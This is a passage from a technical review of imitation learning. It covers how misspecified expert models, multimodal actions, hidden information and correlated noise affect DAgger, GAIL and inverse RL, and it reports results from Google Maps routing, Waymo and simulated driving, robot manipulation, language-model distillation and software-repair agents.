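If a method assumes the expert is strictly optimal, a single wrong turn in the recordings can rule out the true reward. The Boltzmann model tolerates wrong turns, but it uses their frequency to estimate how much the options differ in value. Suppose a driver has a β of 4 by day, when choosing between two roads whose values differ by 0.5, and a β of 1 at night, when choosing between two roads whose values differ by 2. β times the difference is 2 in both cases, so the driver picks the better road 88% of the time in each. A method that assumes β = 1 throughout infers a difference of 2 for each pair, which is four times too large for the daytime roads. Getting β wrong by the same factor everywhere would be harmless, because it would only rescale the reward.

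Short-sightedness causes a different error. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person on a grid looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward, unaware of a much larger one farther away. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller. If both rewards are later the same distance away, the learner may take the smaller one, although the person would take the larger. In simulations with random environments and a car, the accuracy of the inferred reward depended far more on whether the method used the right model of the person than on the kind of irrationality. With the right model, some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer.

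*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in the behavioral model can lead to very large errors in the reward. It doesn't show how large the errors usually are. A team can test its own case by fitting the reward under several values of β and several planning horizons, then training a policy on each. If the policies behave differently, the learned policy depends on an assumption about the expert that needs evidence.

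With the right model, IRL can outperform its expert. Suppose a driver takes a wrong turn at 10% of junctions and any wrong turn ruins the trip. Only 35% of trips with ten junctions succeed, and a policy that reproduces the driver's turn probabilities does no better. A learner that infers the destination and treats the wrong turns as mistakes can plan a route without them. A cloned policy could also avoid them by always taking the driver's most frequent turn, but only at junctions with enough recordings.

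Consistent flaws are harder to remove. If the driver never uses a shortcut because they don't know about it, IRL may infer that they dislike it. Even with a correct model of the expert, several rewards can fit the same behavior, so exceeding the expert also requires a way to choose among them.

### Two good ways past a tree

Suppose a drone is flying toward a tree, and the expert turns 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. A policy that outputs one angle and trains on squared error has these options:

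| Policy's angle | Average squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30° left | 1,800 | Passes the tree |
| Always 30° right | 1,800 | Passes the tree |
| Straight ahead | 900 | Hits the tree |

The policy with the lowest loss hits the tree. DAgger's extra labels don't help, because the expert again answers "left" about half the time and "right" the other half.

Swamy and colleagues simulated this with a drone in a forest, where an operator demonstrated many ways around the trees. DAgger's policy crashed into the first tree. DAeQuIL, their method that learns a loss from chosen moments, got much farther over ten trials on the same forest layout. The two moments were a warning of an imminent crash and the *absolute* difference between the current and proposed headings. Left and right turns of 30 degrees both have an absolute difference of 30, so they no longer cancel out. The expert turned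 sharply whenever the warning was on, so the learned policy also turned sharply. This worked because the operator knew that it didn't matter which way the drone turned.

Ke and colleagues change the measure of mismatch instead. Behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert to the learner, which is infinite if the learner never does something the expert sometimes does. A policy with a single peak therefore spreads out to cover both sides of the tree and the tree itself. The *reverse* KL divergence penalizes the learner for doing things the expert rarely does. If the expert flies straight once in 1,000 times, always flying straight has a reverse KL of 6.9, and always turning left has 0.7.

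GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence can favor either committing to one of the expert's behaviors or trying to cover them all. On a small grid where the expert went left or right around a bad central cell, the best policy under reverse KL chose one side, while the best policies under ordinary KL and Jensen–Shannon went through the middle. Reverse KL had a smaller advantage in a test with three actions, two of which the expert used equally often. Policies trained with ordinary KL or Jensen–Shannon took the third action 22% of the time, compared with 17% for the policy trained with reverse KL.

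The problem at the tree therefore comes from the loss and the policy class, and it can affect both kinds of remedy. A DAgger policy that can represent an action distribution with two separate peaks could also pass the tree, if its inputs show which side it has already started toward. IRL that recovers a reward can give both sides the same reward. To find the problem in existing data, a team can plot the expert's actions in nearly identical states and check whether the policy's action falls in a gap between clusters.

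### An expert who sees more than the learner

Developers often train an expert program in a simulator, where it has full knowledge of the state, then use it to teach a learner that has only a camera. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) explains that this worked for the self-driving car in *Learning by Cheating* (Chen et al., 2019) because the learner could recover from the image what the expert knew.

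A history of observations may supply information that a single image lacks. In the earlier five-lever game, Swamy and colleagues found that learners trained on their own rollouts matched the expert after 2,000 pulls whenever the feedback carried any information. Cloning succeeded at some noise levels and failed at others that were only slightly different. It worked across a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes, because the recordings then included more of the situations the learner would face. On several control tasks, access to the history made clones worse, while learners trained on rollouts used it to work out the hidden information.

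For this to work, the hidden information has to stay relevant long enough for the learner to infer it. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) measure the remaining uncertainty at each step as one minus the probability of the most likely state, given everything the learner has seen. A learner that acts on its best possible estimate of the state loses at most twice the sum of these uncertainties, as a share of the maximum return. If the learner is 99.9% sure on average at each of 100 steps, it loses at most 20% of the maximum return.

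They found that random dynamics make copying an informed expert harder. If actions have predictable effects, the learner can combine past observations to work out the state, but random effects keep adding uncertainty. In simulated walking and running tasks, DAgger with an informed expert became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added motor noise. Training the *expert* with extra motor noise sometimes produced a better teacher, probably because such an expert acts similarly in similar states, so confusing two of them matters less.

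Sometimes the expert's label is right for the expert but wrong for the learner. Suppose a road forks and one branch is blocked. The expert knows which one, but the learner would have to read a sign just off the road. DAgger's labels are "left" in half the episodes and "right" in the other half, but never "read the sign", because the expert has no reason to stop and read it. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that the best a student can do on such labels, under the usual loss, is match the teacher's answers averaged over what the teacher might know, which at the fork means guessing. If a wrong guess loses 100 steps, guessing loses 50 steps on average, while reading the sign might take one.

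More queries can't fix this, but practice on a learned reward might, if the reward is low at the barrier, where the expert never goes. The learner could then discover that reading the sign earns more reward. However, IRL also has trouble with hidden information. If a driver stops for a police officer's hand signal that the recordings omit, IRL may infer that the driver dislikes the junction.

Language-model teachers show a similar mismatch. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a teacher given the answer stops hesitating, but a student without it may need to hesitate and check. One of the review's suggestions is to give the teacher only partial information, such as feedback on an error. Another option is to give the learner more information. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), the learner receives a memory of past observations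 and a sequence of moves planned from the initial scene.

A team can check for hidden information by training a model to predict the expert's extra inputs from the learner's history. Song and colleagues ran such a test and found persistent errors, especially early in episodes. A weak prediction model can also cause such errors, so it is worth trying a larger one before attributing the errors to missing information.

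### Noise that lasts from one step to the next

Independent errors in the recordings tend to average out, but errors caused by a steady wind don't. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot who tries to fly a drone straight on a windy day. The wind pushes the drone to the left and also turns its next recorded heading to the left. A policy cloned from these recordings can learn to turn further left when the drone is already on the left.

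Suppose the pilot steers back by 0.5 degrees for every meter off the line. A gust that moves the drone one meter also turns the recorded heading one degree in the same direction, and gusts cause 80% of the variance in position. The best straight-line fit to the recordings is then −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3 degrees per meter, so the clone steers away from the line. More recordings only make this wrong estimate more precise. Unlike in the brake-light examples, the recordings here omit a common cause, the gusts, which affect both position and heading.

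A live query avoids the problem because the pilot reports the intended heading, without the wind's effect. Recording the pilot's control inputs instead of the drone's actual heading may also avoid it. GAIL does not avoid it, because it trains the policy to match the recorded swerves.

When only the distorted recordings exist, it can help to use an *instrumental variable*, a quantity that influences the input but is unrelated to the noise. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a naive model may predict that raising prices increases sales. Fuel costs change prices without changing demand, so they can be used to estimate the real effect of price on sales.

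For the drone, Swamy and colleagues use its position from before the current gust. In the recordings where the drone was one meter to the left at that earlier time, it might now be 0.6 meters to the left on average, with an average recorded heading of 0.3 degrees to the right. The later gusts average out within this group, so dividing 0.3 by 0.6 gives the pilot's true rule of 0.5 degrees per meter.

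They turn this idea into two algorithms. DoubIL clones the expert, uses the clone and a simulator to generate a new current state from each earlier one, and then trains a second policy to predict the recorded actions from the new states. The simulated gusts are unrelated to the recorded ones, which removes the false link. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains an adversary to predict the policy's errors from the earlier state, and adjusts the policy until the adversary can't. Both algorithms did much better than cloning on simulated running tasks with added noise, and nearly matched the expert given enough data. Their error bounds still grow with T², and the bounds loosen as the noise lasts longer, because an older state predicts the current one less well.

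With plenty of data, a large difference between the clone and the corrected policy also suggests lasting noise, which matters in the states where the two differ most. If the corrected policy later flies on a calmer day, it can even outperform the recorded expert.

Hidden information and lasting noise can occur together. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives an example in which airline staff know about seasonal events that the data omit, while changing operating costs distort prices without their knowledge. The learner should infer the events from the history but ignore the costs. The paper's algorithm, DML-IL, uses only the history up to k steps ago, where k is how long the noise lasts. It learns to generate the next k steps from that history, then trains a policy on the generated histories.

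Trained on 40 recordings of 500 steps each, DML-IL beat cloning and ResiduIL on a ticket-pricing simulation and three running tasks. In the pricing task, cloned policies scored close to a random policy, even with access to the history. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well as ResiduIL, because the older history revealed little about current events. DML-IL also assumes that the noise is added to the action, which Shao and colleagues consider unrealistic for much of healthcare. The data generally can't confirm the choice of k.

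### The assumptions by method

"Needed" means that the method can fail without the property, even with plenty of data.

| Property of the expert | DAgger | GAIL | Reward-recovering IRL | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent in states it normally avoids | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | The expert often fails after taking over from the learner |
| Choices follow a known model of reward | Not needed, but copies flaws | Not needed, but copies flaws | Needed | The trained policy changes with the assumed β or planning horizon |
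| One good action per state | Needed if the loss averages actions | Sometimes needed | Not needed | The policy's action falls between clusters of expert actions |
| No information that the learner can't infer | Needed | Needed for a full match, though practice may find a substitute | Needed unless the model includes the hidden information | The learner's history doesn't predict the expert's extra inputs |
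| No lasting noise in recorded actions | Needed for demonstrations, not for live labels | Needed | Needed unless the model includes the noise | A clone and an instrument-based policy disagree |

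## Results in vehicles, robots and language models

Corrections and a learned reward are rarely equally feasible for a large project. Google had more than a hundred million recorded trips and a complete road map, but no practical way to ask drivers what they would do on roads they never took. Developers of driving software can now ask a program instead of a person for corrections, and one language model can label another's text using only some computing time. These circumstances explain much of what each team did, and they limit what readers can conclude about the methods from the results.

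### Route preferences in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used IRL to recommend routes that match people's habits. The states are the road network's segments, about 200 million of them, and the actions are turns. They trained on 110 million trips and validated on another 10 million.

Maximum-entropy IRL must recompute the probabilities of all routes whenever the reward changes, which is very slow on a network this large. The researchers therefore applied the probabilistic model only to the first few steps of a route and assumed that the driver takes the best route from there. With ten probabilistic steps, training was 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL, and the routes were slightly more accurate.

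The table shows how often the recommended route matched the recorded one exactly.

| Method | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine cities | Two-wheelers, nine cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| IRL, simple linear reward | – | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| IRL, full reward | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The paper's headline gains of 16% and 24% are relative to the hand-tuned penalties. They correspond to about 7 and 11 percentage points.

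Most of the gain came from a richer reward rather than a better IRL algorithm. The full reward combines a neural network with a separate adjustable number for every road segment, 360 million parameters in all. Maximum-entropy IRL with the same kind of reward matched 50.1% of driving routes in the nine cities, 0.2 percentage points less than the new algorithm. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The learned reward canceled this error, but a number learned for one road doesn't correct errors on others. Rewards trained in one region also predicted routes less well elsewhere.

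A reward suits this task because the destination changes with every trip, while the preference for smooth roads or gentle hills stays the same. A policy stored as a table would need a separate set of actions for each destination and would be about 200 million times as large as a table of rewards. Google can instead compute the reward of each road segment once, store it, and let an ordinary route-search program find the best path.

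The experiment shows that learned costs beat hand-tuned ones, but it included neither a cloned policy nor live labels, so it doesn't show that IRL beats other kinds of imitation. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some of them may have just followed its suggestions. Training the worldwide model took 1.4 years of GPU time, even with an exact map and predictable turns.

### Adversarial imitation at Waymo

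A car in traffic has no equivalent of the road map, because other road users move too. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, compared four ways of training a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments:

- Behavior cloning.
- MGAIL, a version of GAIL that also uses the simulator's equations for the car's motion to work out how to change the policy.
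- Reinforcement learning alone, with a hand-written penalty for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road.
- A combination of reinforcement learning on that penalty and behavior cloning.

The table shows the share of test segments with a collision or a departure from the road. All four policies were trained on the full dataset. "Progress" is the distance the policy covered relative to the human driver's.

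| Method | Failures, all segments | Failures, hardest 1% | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 4.35% | 9.74% | 99.0% |
| MGAIL | 2.48% | 7.28% | 99.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.66% | 5.29% | 77.8% |
| Combination | 3.35% | 3.72% | 95.3% |

MGAIL had 43% fewer failures than cloning across all segments. This supports the idea that training on a learned reward can correct mistakes that remain after cloning, and few other results test adversarial imitation on this much real driving data. However, the training method may not account for the whole difference, because the policies also differed in other ways. For example, the clone chose among 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration.

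The paper emphasizes the combination of imitation and a hand-written penalty, which had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest segments when both were trained on the hardest tenth of the data. MGAIL was safer on ordinary driving. The evidence for adding the penalty therefore comes from the dangerous segments, where human examples are scarce.

A sample of 80 failures, 40 from each method, suggests why the penalty helped there. MGAIL clipped another object 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for the combination. A car that brushes a parked van drives almost the same way as one that just misses it, so a discriminator may barely distinguish the two, while a penalty based on distance does separate them.

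In 15 of the combination's 40 failures, another vehicle hit the car after the policy departed from what the human driver had done. The simulator replays the other vehicles' recorded movements, so they cannot brake for a car that is somewhere the human driver was not. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, notes that GAIL-trained policies can serve as the other drivers in a simulation, which would let the traffic react.

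Waymo's experiment has no DAgger arm. The later driving studies have one, but they leave out learned rewards.

### Driving corrections from programs

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out that valid expert labels for driving are hard to obtain at scale. Several groups solved this in 2026 by having a program with full access to the simulator's state serve as the expert.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the simplest expert, a program. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at intersections. When the learner left its route, the program computed a smooth path that would return it to the human driver's position in the lane within two to three seconds, without too much sideways force.

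Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, instead trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator that renders no images. The teacher then labeled the states that two camera-based policies, LTFv6 and VaVAM, reached in a realistic but much slower simulator. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, also trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, but their learner practiced in a world of simple boxes before adapting to real camera images.

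All three studies compared corrections with more imitation of recorded driving. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Study and policy | Before | Imitating recordings | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, openpilot | 37.7 | 76.6 | 90.7 |
| Da Col and colleagues, LTFv6 | 26.5 | 12.8 | 41.8 |
| Da Col and colleagues, VaVAM | 3.9 | 25.2 | 37.1 |
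| Rowe and colleagues, DrivoR | – | 18.6 | 30.1 |

Corrections scored higher in every comparison, by 12 to 29 points. The LTFv6 row also illustrates covariate shift. Fine-tuning on recordings reduced the average distance between the policy's planned path and the human driver's from 4.34 meters to 0.60, but the driving score fell by half.

Rowe and colleagues gained another 3.1 points by letting the learner control every vehicle in the scene. The cars then encountered one another in varied ways, and each simulated step provided a training example for every car. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of the extra examples.

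#### What the corrections fixed

Gao and colleagues' ablations show that corrections help mainly with the mistakes they address. Their program corrected the car's path but never instructed it to slow down. Across 433 test scenes, failures from leaving the road or the route fell from 56 to 16, while front collisions stayed at 15. When the researchers removed the corrected examples from the final round of training, the score dropped by 11.7 points.

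Braking depended on a separate hand-written rule that limited the car's speed according to its estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without this rule and two minor ones, front collisions rose to 76 and the score fell by 15 points, slightly more than the corrections had added. Lao Siji came third in an international driving challenge, but without these rules it was no better than a competing policy trained in the same simulator. The team used the 433 scenes to choose its settings, so the score of 90.7 is probably a little high.

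One of these ablations comes close to comparing corrections with a reward. In an earlier version without corrected paths, the researchers penalized the learner whenever its planned path came within 30 centimeters of a road edge or another vehicle. Training on rollouts with this penalty raised the score by 11.1 points. With corrections included, the penalty gave no further measurable improvement. The learner seems to learn much the same steering from either signal, although the tests used different versions of the policy, and the researchers wrote the penalty by hand rather than learning it from demonstrations.

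Recorded human drives did not substitute well for an expert. A recording shows what someone did from another position and at another moment in the traffic. Da Col and colleagues tested a method that steers the learner back toward the recorded path whenever it strays by more than three meters. The method scored 32.9 with LTFv6 and 30.7 with VaVAM, compared with 41.8 and 37.1 for the teacher's labels.

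#### What a correction costs

In Da Col and colleagues' system, one round with VaVAM covers 32 scenes of 20 seconds, or 6,400 states. Collecting the rollouts takes 524 seconds on eight GPUs, labeling takes 13.5 seconds, and updating the policy takes 6. The teacher therefore labels about 470 states a second, and labeling accounts for only 2.5% of the round's time. Running fewer rollouts would shorten the round, but making fewer queries, which matters so much with a human expert, would save almost no time here.

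The teacher also has to be trained. In a simplified test without camera images, the learner needed 6,800 episodes of corrections to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. But the teacher had already trained for 22 million episodes. Rowe and colleagues report that corrections needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images, but that figure also leaves out the teacher's 25 billion steps. Using a teacher moves the trial and error into a simulator that takes less compute to run, and a team can reuse the same teacher for several learners.

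The policy trained directly with reinforcement learning also drove slightly better in the end, covering 3.47 kilometers per collision or road departure, compared with 2.86 for the corrected learner and 3.17 for the teacher. The corrected learner is trained to copy the teacher, whereas reinforcement learning can keep increasing its reward.

Labels can be hard to obtain even when the expert is a program. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) assigned patients to physicians using an optimization program as the expert, which had to solve a difficult planning problem for each label. Accepting any plan within 2% of the best possible one roughly halved the computation, and the resulting policy was about as good.

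#### A better driver can be a worse teacher

Da Col and colleagues also tried a teacher with a memory of earlier steps. It drove 3.74 kilometers per failure, compared with 3.17 for their usual teacher, but its student drove only 2.08, compared with 2.86 for the usual teacher's student. The stronger teacher based some decisions on its memory, which the student couldn't see and which is missing when the software places the teacher in a state that the student has just reached.

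In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened their expert by hiding everything outside the student's field of view. On a standard set of simulated routes, this expert had a success rate of 82%, compared with 92% for the planning program it was based on. When the restriction was removed, the student's success rate was 2.9 points lower, though the comparison used only one trained policy for each version.

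The timing of takeovers mattered more. The software leaves the learner in control as long as braking could still prevent a crash, and takes over when only another maneuver could. The learner therefore reaches dangerous states, but early enough for the expert to demonstrate a way out. A comparison method that took over sooner collected about three times as many examples, but its learner succeeded on only 67.4% of routes, compared with 73.3% for the learner trained with later takeovers. Giving the comparison method the modified expert did not improve its results.

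Unlike HG-DAgger, Zhong and colleagues' method also labels states from before the takeover, including the approach to a collision. Removing these earlier labels lowered the success rate by 5.6 percentage points. The full method raised success on unfamiliar types of obstacle from 55% to 63%. The policy trained this way used a newer vision-language network than the original policy, but corrections also helped when both policies used the same network.

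A rival system, TakeVLA, adds reinforcement learning after its corrections and has a reported success rate of 73.7%. Zhong and colleagues' reconstruction without that stage reached 67.4%. The two versions also used different training software, so the six-point difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

Higher scores don't always mean safer driving. After corrections, LTFv6 caused collisions in 23% of scenes, up from 10%, partly because it drove farther before something ended the run. In Rowe and colleagues' hardest test, a policy cloned from human drivers scored 32.5, compared with 21.6 for the corrected policy, by driving fast enough to escape aggressive vehicles. Across all tests, the cloned policy crashed at an average speed of 5.3 meters per second, compared with 2.0 for the corrected policy.

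### Robots that learn from attempts as well as corrections

Robot arms rarely have a program that can serve as the expert. *Physical AI* notes that each practice attempt takes time, equipment and energy, and often a person to supervise it and reset the scene. A failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

It therefore makes sense to learn from every attempt, including the bad ones. RECAP, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, uses the learner's own actions as well as the expert's:

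1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, with a person taking over when necessary. Mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Train a value model on all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
4. Mark each action as good or bad according to whether it led to more progress than the model expected. Count the person's corrections as good.
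5. Retrain the policy on all the data, with the good or bad mark as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, set this input to "good".

Suppose the value model predicts that 200 steps remain. If it predicts 120 fifty steps later, the robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50 steps, and its actions count as good. If it instead predicts 180, the robot has made only 20 steps of progress, and the same actions count as bad.

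Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour, and the failure rate fell by about half. These gains come from the whole method, so they can't be credited to the corrections or the value model alone.

Unlike IRL, RECAP learns what is good from people's records of which attempts succeeded. This is a much easier problem, but it requires a task with a recognizable end, like folding a shirt or filling a cup, rather than one like driving politely.

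### On-policy distillation: DAgger for text

In language modeling, the expert is often a larger model, called the *teacher*, and the learner is a smaller *student*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Fine-tuning the student on text that the teacher wrote is behavior cloning. *On-policy distillation* labels the student's own text instead:

1. The student writes an answer.
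2. The teacher processes that answer and computes, at every position, how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
3. The student adjusts its probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

A common loss is the reverse KL divergence at each position, averaged over the student's own text. For a single token a in state s, it contributes

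log π(a | s) − log π_E(a | s),

where π is the student and π_E the teacher. If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%, the contribution is log 20, or about 3.0. If the teacher gives it 50%, the contribution is only 0.18. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the tokens where the student went wrong.

The teacher can label a 1,000-token answer in a single pass because it doesn't have to write anything. Each label also contains more information than a human correction would, because it gives a probability for every alternative token. Unlike DAgger, the method usually trains only on the latest answers, so DAgger's proof doesn't directly apply.

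*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* points out that students in distillation typically can't represent the teacher's policy exactly. The favorable results for behavior cloning assume that they can, so distillation is a good setting for testing whether live labels help.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) found such a benefit in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. They varied the share of training text that the student generated. This share is much like DAgger's β, except that it mixes whole texts instead of single steps. On summarization, translation and arithmetic, training on the student's own text improved the student about 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did, averaged over several student sizes.

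Later work applied the method to long mathematical reasoning. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter student model that had trained on 400,000 worked solutions and solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. About 150 training steps with a larger teacher's labels raised this to 70%. The researchers extrapolated that fine-tuning on recorded solutions would need around 2 million examples to do as well, though they did not train on that many. They estimated that using the teacher's labels took 9 to 30 times less computation.

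The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Yang, Li and colleagues, compares expert labels with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. On the same contest, their 8-billion-parameter model reached 74.4% with on-policy distillation and 67.6% with reinforcement learning. Distillation used 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning 17,920. The contest has only 30 problems, so the difference in scores amounts to about two problems, but the tenfold difference in computation is substantial. As in the driving studies, the figure for distillation excludes the resources used to create the teacher. The reward came from checking answers, so this comparison doesn't test rewards learned from demonstrations.

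### Corrections for software agents

A language model that repairs software works over multiple turns, opening files, editing code, running tests and reacting to the results. Its errors can therefore compound, as they do in driving.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have a student language model begin each software repair and a stronger model take over partway through. The stronger model has to continue from whatever the student has done, including its mistakes. The student then learns from repairs that pass the software's tests.

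On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, this improved on ordinary imitation by 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and by 13% for one with 32 billion. These improvements are relative, so if ordinary imitation fixed 40 bugs in 100, a 14% improvement would mean fixing about 46.

The comparison isolates the effect of corrections fairly well. The researchers used the tests to filter the training data in both conditions, so the filter alone can't explain the difference. The tests also protect against a poor expert, since they exclude any correction that doesn't lead to a working repair. Few driving or robot projects have such a reliable filter.

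A query takes more compute here than in ordinary distillation, though, because the stronger model has to complete the repair over many turns and test runs instead of processing the student's text once.

### Learning a reward from text

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and training software agents requires tests. When neither is available, a discriminator can compare the student's text with examples from the expert, as in GAIL.

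Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The method consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. A student with 14 billion parameters scored close to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of general chat prompts. An automatic judge scored the answers, and such judges can favor a polished style, which training with a discriminator might produce.

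In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai and Provilkov use a similar approach to teach reasoning. The critic receives two answers to a question, one from the expert and one from the learner, and has to identify the expert's. The learner can reason in any way, as long as the critic can't reliably tell its answer from the expert's. On number puzzles, mathematics problems and poetry, the method beat others that had no answer checker. The poetry result is the most interesting, because no program can check whether a poem is good. For the number puzzles, a simple checker would provide a more reliable reward.

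A learned reward can help even when the student generates no new text during training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adapted IRL to train on a fixed set of examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it did well on the tasks and preserved more variety in the answers. This version avoids the computation needed to generate text during training, but the student no longer trains in the states that its own mistakes create.

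These studies mainly compare a learned reward with fine-tuning or with other methods that lack a checker. A learned reward might still do worse than a teacher's token-by-token labels when both are available, because the labels show which tokens were wrong, while the student has to infer this from a score for a complete answer.

### Three facts that separate the cases

Most of the differences between these projects come from how hard it is to query the expert, how good the simulator is, and whether the results can be checked.

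| Case | Price of an expert query | Simulator for practice | Can someone check the result? | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route choice | High, because drivers would have to judge unfamiliar roads | An exact map | Only against recorded choices | IRL |
| Driving | Very low once a teacher program exists | Good, but replayed traffic doesn't react | Collisions yes, considerate driving hardly | Corrections, or imitation plus a written penalty |
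| Robot manipulation | A person's time | Often poor for touch and contact | Usually, by looking | Demonstrations, takeovers and a learned value |
| Reasoning, with an open teacher | One pass over the text | Not needed, since each token simply extends the text | Often | On-policy distillation |
| Software repair | A stronger model finishes the job | The software itself | Yes, with tests | Corrections filtered by tests |
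| Open-ended writing, with a closed teacher | Token labels unavailable | Not needed | Not reliably | A discriminator |

When a query takes only computing time, the break-even rule for live labels matters much less, because rollouts then use the most resources. Text is the most favorable case, since generating it provides both the practice and the states to label. Robot manipulation is the hardest, because both practice and corrections take a person's time.

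None of the large-scale studies above compares DAgger with a reward learned from demonstrations using the same starting policy, recordings and amount of practice. Waymo tested adversarial imitation without corrections, while the 2026 driving studies used corrections but no learned reward. Qwen's comparison used a reward based on checked answers. OVI's comparison with DAgger is closer, but it involves small control tasks and a value function learned with live queries.

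Driving would be a good place to run the missing experiment. A team could improve the same camera-based policy in the same simulator, once with a teacher's labels and once with a discriminator trained on human drives. It would have to include the teacher's training in the resources used and report rollouts and queries separately. It should also test both policies on something the teacher's reward leaves out, such as how much room they give a cyclist. The teachers in these studies learned from rewards that engineers wrote, so their labels can reflect only what the engineers thought to include, while human recordings may contain what they left out.
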